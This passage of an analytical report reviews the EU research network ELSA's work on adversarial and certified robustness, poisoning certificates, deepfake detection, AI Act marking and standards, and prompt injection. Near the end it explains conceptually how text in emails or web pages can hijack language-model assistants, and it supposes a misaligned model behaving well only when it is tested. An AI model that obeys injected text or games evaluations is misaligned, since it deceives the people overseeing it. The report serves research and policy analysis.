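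The detectors rank in almost the same order in the drift test as they do before any attack in the table above, with only DREBIN and DeepTrust swapped. False alarms could explain the swap. At the table's error rates, in a round of 25,000 apps, DREBIN would have an F1 of 0.856 and DeepTrust 0.837, because DeepTrust would flag about 220 harmless apps and DREBIN only 81. So the drift test seems mostly to measure ordinary accuracy. DeepTrust's defences made little difference either way.

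McFadden and colleagues give a clearer answer because they studied drift and attacks in the same detectors. The usual remedy for drift is active learning, in which experts label a selection of new apps and the detector retrains on them. When they tried this on detectors hardened against attack, accuracy recovered but robustness fell. Retraining on ordinary new apps probably overwrites some of what the detector learned from apps altered to evade it. A combined method preserved both accuracy and robustness.

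The answer to ELSA's question is therefore no, at least for the methods tried so far. Making a detector robust to attack doesn't also make it robust to drift, and improving one kind of robustness can reduce the other, but developers can achieve both by working on them together.

ELSA's driving benchmark, the BRAVO Challenge, also found that one kind of reliability doesn't imply another, since models that labelled street scenes well in bad weather were no more likely to notice strange objects on the road. Valeo's AI lab ran the challenge in 2024 as an ELSA initiative under the same EU grant, and *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100 submissions. A model had to label every pixel of a scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and notice objects of kinds it had never seen in training.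 The scores for labelling and for unknown objects were uncorrelated across all submissions. The ranking used their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A team from Eindhoven University of Technology won with 77.9, against 47.1 for the best baseline, by adding a very simple output layer to a vision model that had already learned from a huge collection of images. Entrants could also train on several driving datasets, but the best entry that did so reached only 62.6.

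### What a certificate would prove

All these scores are empirical. When DeepTrust catches 249 apps after 100 changes, one attack has failed on those apps, but a better one might succeed. Certified robustness would rule out that possibility.

A classifier f is certifiably robust at an input x if there is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), a set of changed versions of x. For images, S(x) usually contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a small number ε. For the feature-list test, it would contain every permitted list that differs from the original in at most 100 entries.

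If any entry may change, there are about 10¹²⁹ of these lists with exactly 25 changes, too many to check one by one. A proof has to cover all the lists at once, usually by calculating bounds on the network's output.

#### A small example

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and calculates

y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

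The original input is x₁ = x₂ = 1, which gives y = −2. Now suppose an attacker can move each input by up to 1, so both lie between 0 and 2. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, follows these ranges through the network:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 4, and x₁ − x₂ between −2 and 2.
2. Replacing negative values with 0 leaves the ranges 0 to 4 and 0 to 2.
3. The output y therefore lies between −4 + 0 = −4 and −0 + 2 = 2.

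If the network raises an alarm when y is above 1, these bounds don't prove that the alarm stays off, because they allow values up to 2. The true range is −4 to 0, so no permitted change can set off the alarm. For y to reach 2, the first term would have to be 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and then the second term is 0 as well. The interval bounds are too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

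For a whole layer with weights W and offsets b, the method tracks the centre μ and radius r of each range. The layer maps these to Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes little more computation than running the network normally. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods for training certifiable networks are based on it. However, the ranges grow looser from layer to layer, so a certificate that needs tight bounds fails even when the network is robust.

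#### Why certificates scale poorly

Exact bounds take much more computation. Each max(0, ·) unit whose input could be positive or negative splits the problem into two cases, so n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Good solvers skip most of these combinations, but large networks have an enormous number of units. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) reports 28,800 units in just the first layer of a small network that reads traffic signs.

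The method finds a set of altered images for which the network's answer provably stays correct. The tests used images of 32 × 32 pixels, in which an attacker could repaint one patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels. The new method met the goal of covering 90% of the harmless alterations within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for its predecessor. This is progress, but the test images were much smaller than those from a car's camera, which usually have a million pixels or more.

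The kind of change that a certificate covers is an equally serious limit. It is easy to define a box of pixel values, a patch or a maximum number of changed features. For malware, the relevant set is all changes that leave an app working and still malicious, and nobody has a formula for that. A certificate for feature lists would also be valid for real apps, as long as the number of changed features stayed within the maximum, but it would require robustness to many lists that no working app could produce.

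#### A certificate for training data

The example network comes from work by Lorenz and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS 2025 and partly funded by ELSA (grant 101070617). Co-author Fritz is ELSA's coordinator. Their method certifies against changes to the training data rather than to the input, so it protects against attackers who poison that data. It guarantees that every model that could result from the permitted changes gives the right answer on a given test input.

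The method calculates the lowest and highest value that each parameter could have after each training step. Earlier methods used intervals for this, and their errors built up from step to step, sometimes until the bounds were useless. Lorenz and colleagues solve each step exactly and simplify only between steps.

The main test is a standard toy problem with 100 training points in two interlocking half-circles. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, the method certified correct answers for 81.4% of test points, compared with 71.5% and 69.0% for two earlier methods. It was no better than the earlier methods for changes a tenth or a hundredth as large.

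It can also handle more complex changes. In a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people had overstated their mental health by one step. They proved that 91.5% of the model's predictions would stay the same whatever the true answers were. However, the model was right only 56.3% of the time, and proving that a prediction is stable does not correct it if it is wrong.

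The method is very slow. One pass through the toy data takes about 19 seconds even for the smallest changes, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 seconds for the earlier methods. The first pass took 4.79 seconds for a network with 102 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. If DeepTrust's networks use all the DREBIN features, the first layer of each has about 374 million weights. Lorenz and colleagues expect their method to become faster, as certification against changed inputs did after a similarly slow start. But it would have to become many orders of magnitude faster before it could certify a detector like DeepTrust.

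## Human oversight, deepfakes and language models

ELSA's third grand challenge, human agency and oversight, is to keep AI systems "our servants and not our masters", which requires laws and institutions as well as better models. The agenda appeared nine months after ChatGPT's release, when convincing chatbots and fake images were new to most people.

### Does oversight require understanding?

In its agenda, ELSA argues that people can oversee a system only if they can anticipate what it will do, which requires understanding why it produces its outputs, both in general and in particular cases. Deep learning models are mostly too opaque for this. ELSA concludes that until they become interpretable, meaningful oversight is impossible and nobody can call the systems built on them safe and secure.

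The weak point is the assumption that anticipating a system's behaviour requires understanding how it works. Doctors could anticipate aspirin's effects well enough from experience for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Regulators oversee medicines mainly through trials, reports of side effects and the power to withdraw a product. Evidence from tests that a model is reliable could support the oversight of AI in the same way, even if no one can explain the model's inner workings.

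But a good record predicts future results only under similar conditions. The malware detector DREBIN did well until an attacker set out to evade it, a problem that a headache drug such as aspirin doesn't face.

An error rate also doesn't help much with an individual case. If a model is right 95% of the time, a caseworker reviewing its decisions still doesn't know which 5% to overrule. A person who is refused a benefit also wants a reason. Angelov's group at Lancaster holds that people must be able to judge whether good reasons support an output.

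An explanation helps the caseworker only if it looks different when the model is wrong, but explanations may look the same either way. ELSA concedes that some popular explanations may show only correlations, and that a universal measure of interpretability may be impossible without involving people. A reliable confidence score could be more useful than a poor explanation.

So "impossible" is too strong. Testing may be enough to decide whether to use a system in stable conditions. To overrule individual decisions, people need some sign that the model has gone wrong, and interpretability is one way to get it. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this middle position. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it, but it doesn't require a full account of how the model works.

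### Explaining a decision by example

Angelov's group prefers models that are interpretable by design to explanations added afterwards. Its main method is prototype-based classification, in which a model decides by how closely an input resembles stored examples that a person can look at. The group has applied this to deepfakes, a term its members use for any AI-generated image, in several detectors. One of them, *PUDD* (2024), had ELSA funding. The newest is by Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov (2026), in *UniGADD*, and it works like this:

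1. DINOv2, a large vision model that others had already trained, turns each image into 1,024 numbers. A small extra layer reduces these to 512, which serve as the image's coordinates.
2. Training sorts real photos into clusters and gives each known image generator a cluster of its own. It pulls images in the same cluster together and pushes different clusters apart.
3. A second round of training tightens the clusters of real photos, so that fakes from unknown generators are more likely to fall outside them.
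4. For a new image with coordinates z, the detector measures the distance to the centre μ of every cluster.

It calls the image real if

min ‖z − μ_real‖ < min ‖z − μ_fake‖,

where each minimum runs over all the clusters of that kind. Suppose there were only two coordinates, with real centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a fake one at (2, 3). An image at (1, 1) is 1.41 from the nearest real centre and 2.24 from the fake one, so it counts as real. An image at (2, 2) is 2.83 from the real centres and 1 from the fake one, so it counts as fake.

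A centre is an average rather than an image, so the method picks the training image closest to each centre as its prototype. A content moderator could then compare a suspicious picture with the prototype that determined its classification.

The moderator can check the resemblance but not the distances, because those come from DINOv2, which is as opaque as other large models. In *ProtoExplorer*, de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues (2023) found that prototypes in deepfake video detection tend to be too similar to each other, and that some are harder to interpret than others. Their remedy is a tool that lets analysts delete and replace bad prototypes.

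UniGADD's rule also has no category for unknown generators. Whenever it detects a fake from a new generator, it correctly labels the image as fake, but its explanation wrongly attributes the image to an old generator.

### Fakes from generators a detector has never seen

New image generators keep appearing, so a detector that recognises only old ones soon becomes useless. The University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and the defence group Leonardo built ELSA's multimedia use case around this problem. *Distinguishing Multimodal DeepFakes from Natural Images* (Baraldi, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2023) describes the planned competition and a first dataset of 650,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from captions of real photos. Competitors would have to detect wholly generated images and find the altered parts of real ones. The organisers planned to compare detectors with people and to score the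 detectors' explanations.

The challenge had its first winners at the DFAD workshop on 2 October 2023. A team from ISTI, an Italian research institute, came first, and one from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Michigan State universities came second. Entries to the invoice competition were still open then, so the official count of one competition by February 2024 looks too low. ELSA doesn't seem to have published the comparison with people, which would have been the most relevant result for oversight.

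*Contrasting Deepfakes Diffusion via Contrastive Learning and Global-Local Similarities* (Baraldi, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a much larger dataset, D³. It contains 2.3 million real images with captions from the web and 9.2 million fakes, made by giving each caption to four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF. The team gave the fakes the same mix of file formats as the real images, because otherwise a detector could score well by learning that fakes are PNG files.

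Their detector, CoDE, learns from whole images and small crops, because the traces a generator leaves are often local. It beat a much larger general-purpose model by about five percentage points on fakes from the four generators. For a harder test, the team paired each of 4,800 real images with 12 fakes, from the four generators and eight new ones. CoDE's best version identified 94.7% of these fakes on average.

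This is a strong result, but the figure covers only fake images, so a detector that called every image fake would score 100%. The figure also combines results for familiar generators and new ones, and at least two of the new ones are variants of Stable Diffusion.

Tomczyk and colleagues measured the two cases separately. They left out one of 16 generators at a time, trained on the other 15, and tested on both those 15 and the one left out. Their scores average the accuracy on real and on fake images, so guessing would give 50%. The table compares UniGADD with a simple classifier that also uses DINOv2 and with a 2023 detector by Ojha and colleagues.

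| Generator left out | UniGADD on the others | UniGADD on the one left out | Simple classifier on the one left out | Ojha and colleagues on the one left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 94.80% | 88.50% | 52.50% | 80.79% |
| ProGAN | 91.47% | 82.50% | 45.06% | 67.09% |
| DALL-E 2 | 95.30% | 82.21% | 56.06% | 75.05% |
| Midjourney | 94.51% | 86.97% | 52.50% | 78.05% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 95.13% | 85.51% | 55.00% | 70.37% |
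| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95.13% | 74.25% | 52.06% | 79.68% |

Across all 16 generators, the simple classifier averaged about 91% on those it was trained on and 54% on the others, barely better than chance. UniGADD's scores usually drop much less on generators outside its training data. Its worst result here was, oddly, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it did worse than the older detector even though the training data included the closely related version 1.5. The named generators are old by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about detection of the newest ones.

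Even a detector with 87% accuracy produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If it correctly classifies 87% of real images and 87% of fakes, and a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures of which 100 are fake, it will flag 87 fakes and 1,287 real photos. About 94% of the flags would be false alarms, and an editor who reviews them may well stop checking.

### Marking fakes at the source

The alternative is for generators to mark their own output, which the EU's AI Act now requires. The Act was still a proposal when ELSA wrote its agenda, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as recruitment and medical devices. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

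Article 50's transparency rules require companies that provide generators to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes to label them. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

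ELSA's clearest contribution to the law concerns Article 50. Its coordinator wrote one of three studies that the Commission ordered to inform a code of practice on marking AI-generated content (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) compares signed metadata, unsigned metadata, invisible watermarks and detectors that look for traces of generation, and finds that none is a complete solution.

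With signed metadata, the generator attaches a note to the file saying that AI made the image, together with a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the image or the note. The signed note is very hard to forge, but many websites strip metadata from the images they host, which removes the note. Under C2PA, the leading industry standard, nobody has to check that a signed note is true, and software may accept a signature whose certificate has expired.

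The final code came out in June 2026. Companies that sign it must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Fritz had argued for combining methods, but so had others, and it's hard to say how much his study mattered. He wrote the study as an independent expert under a separate contract with the EU, so it is the work of an ELSA member more than a product of the grant.

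Marking works only if the generator applies it. People who run an open model on their own computer can switch the marking off, and then only detectors like UniGADD are left.

### Who should write the standards?

The rules for high-risk systems depend even more on technical detail. For example, the Act requires these systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify how to measure either. It leaves much of this detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the AI standards at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but most have a strong reason to, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

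In 2023, ELSA doubted that such standards and the certificates based on them would work. It also questioned whether private bodies should write the standards, since this seems to conflict with democratic accountability and public participation. Its researchers held workshops and interviews on AI certification to learn what people in the field do and which technical assumptions they make. According to CORDIS, this work contributed to an analysis of how AI is governed, but CORDIS gives neither the number of interviews nor the findings.

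Karen Yeung of Birmingham was a lead author of the ELSA report behind the agenda's oversight chapter. In the University of Birmingham's later *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, she and the consultant Patricia Shaw argue that companies with enough money can steer the drafting of standards towards their own interests, while the people whom the systems affect have little say. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* raises the same concern about private control and extends it to the checks that systems must pass.

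There is still a good case for private standards. Without them, each company would devise its own proof of safety, and assessors would have no common basis for comparing the evidence. Much of the expertise is also in industry. Yeung and Shaw themselves accept that the process works well for product compatibility and minimum health and safety rules. They would keep it for those purposes, but have the Commission lead the drafting of standards that affect fundamental rights or are politically contested.

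That division seems sensible, since the format of a log file is a technical question and how often a system may wrongly accuse someone of welfare fraud is a political one. But many standards involve both kinds of question, and the Commission is open to lobbying too. The committee also missed its August 2025 deadline, and a more open process could take even longer. It also wouldn't settle ELSA's other doubt, about effectiveness, because even a democratic committee can't write a good robustness test for a large model while researchers don't know how to measure its worst case.

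### Language models that mix up instructions and data

ELSA's diagnosis of language models has held up better than most writing about them from 2023. Secure software keeps commands separate from the data it processes. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and its training makes it good at following instructions, so when an assistant reads an email or a web page for its user, a sentence written by a stranger can act as a command. ELSA points out that security researchers have known for decades that mixing commands with data makes systems insecure. At the time, Microsoft was already building such models into Bing and Office.

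The agenda found no principled remedy. Developers were responding to attacks one by one, in the kind of arms race that ELSA wanted to avoid. A simple filter misses disguised instructions, while one advanced enough to interpret them might follow them. In a 2024 competition, Fritz and others asked teams to protect a secret held by a language model and then let other teams attack, and every defence failed at least once.

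As of 2026, developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over other text they process, and they add monitors and ask for confirmation before risky actions. These measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out. A more principled approach restricts the system around the model so that the part that reads untrusted text can't trigger important actions. This can guarantee security within a threat model, whatever the text contains, but it makes the assistant less useful. The model still can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. Mistakes also do more harm than in 2023 because many models now work as agents with access to files, email and accounts.

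### The risks ELSA set aside

In the language-model chapter, ELSA also mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and alignment (making AI pursue the goals that people intend). It wrote that debates about them "also deserve attention" and then turned to "the imminent risks of the current technology".

The stated reason is urgency, since companies had already released insecure models to millions of people. The choice also suits ELSA's method, because claims about current models can be tested and it's hard to write a threat model for a system that doesn't exist. Some of the work should carry over to future models, because a more capable assistant that follows strangers' instructions would be more dangerous than today's.

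One objection to focusing on current attacks is that this work may not produce methods for controlling very capable systems. Research takes years, so work on those methods has to begin before such systems arrive. ELSA's threat models mostly assume an attacker outside the system. In the alignment problem, the model itself pursues the wrong goal, so there may be no attacker. Such a model could behave well in every test if it had learned that tests matter. Good test results would then be poor evidence of reliability, and the case for understanding the model's inner workings would be much stronger than it is for a deepfake detector.

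ELSA's members took up the subject later. Angelov's list of the network's policy work includes a panel on "Loss of Control" at an EU AI Office workshop. It was reasonable for a network with ten million euros to start with immediate risks. But its agenda has a chapter on keeping machines under human control, and it was a mistake to include no research questions about less immediate risks.
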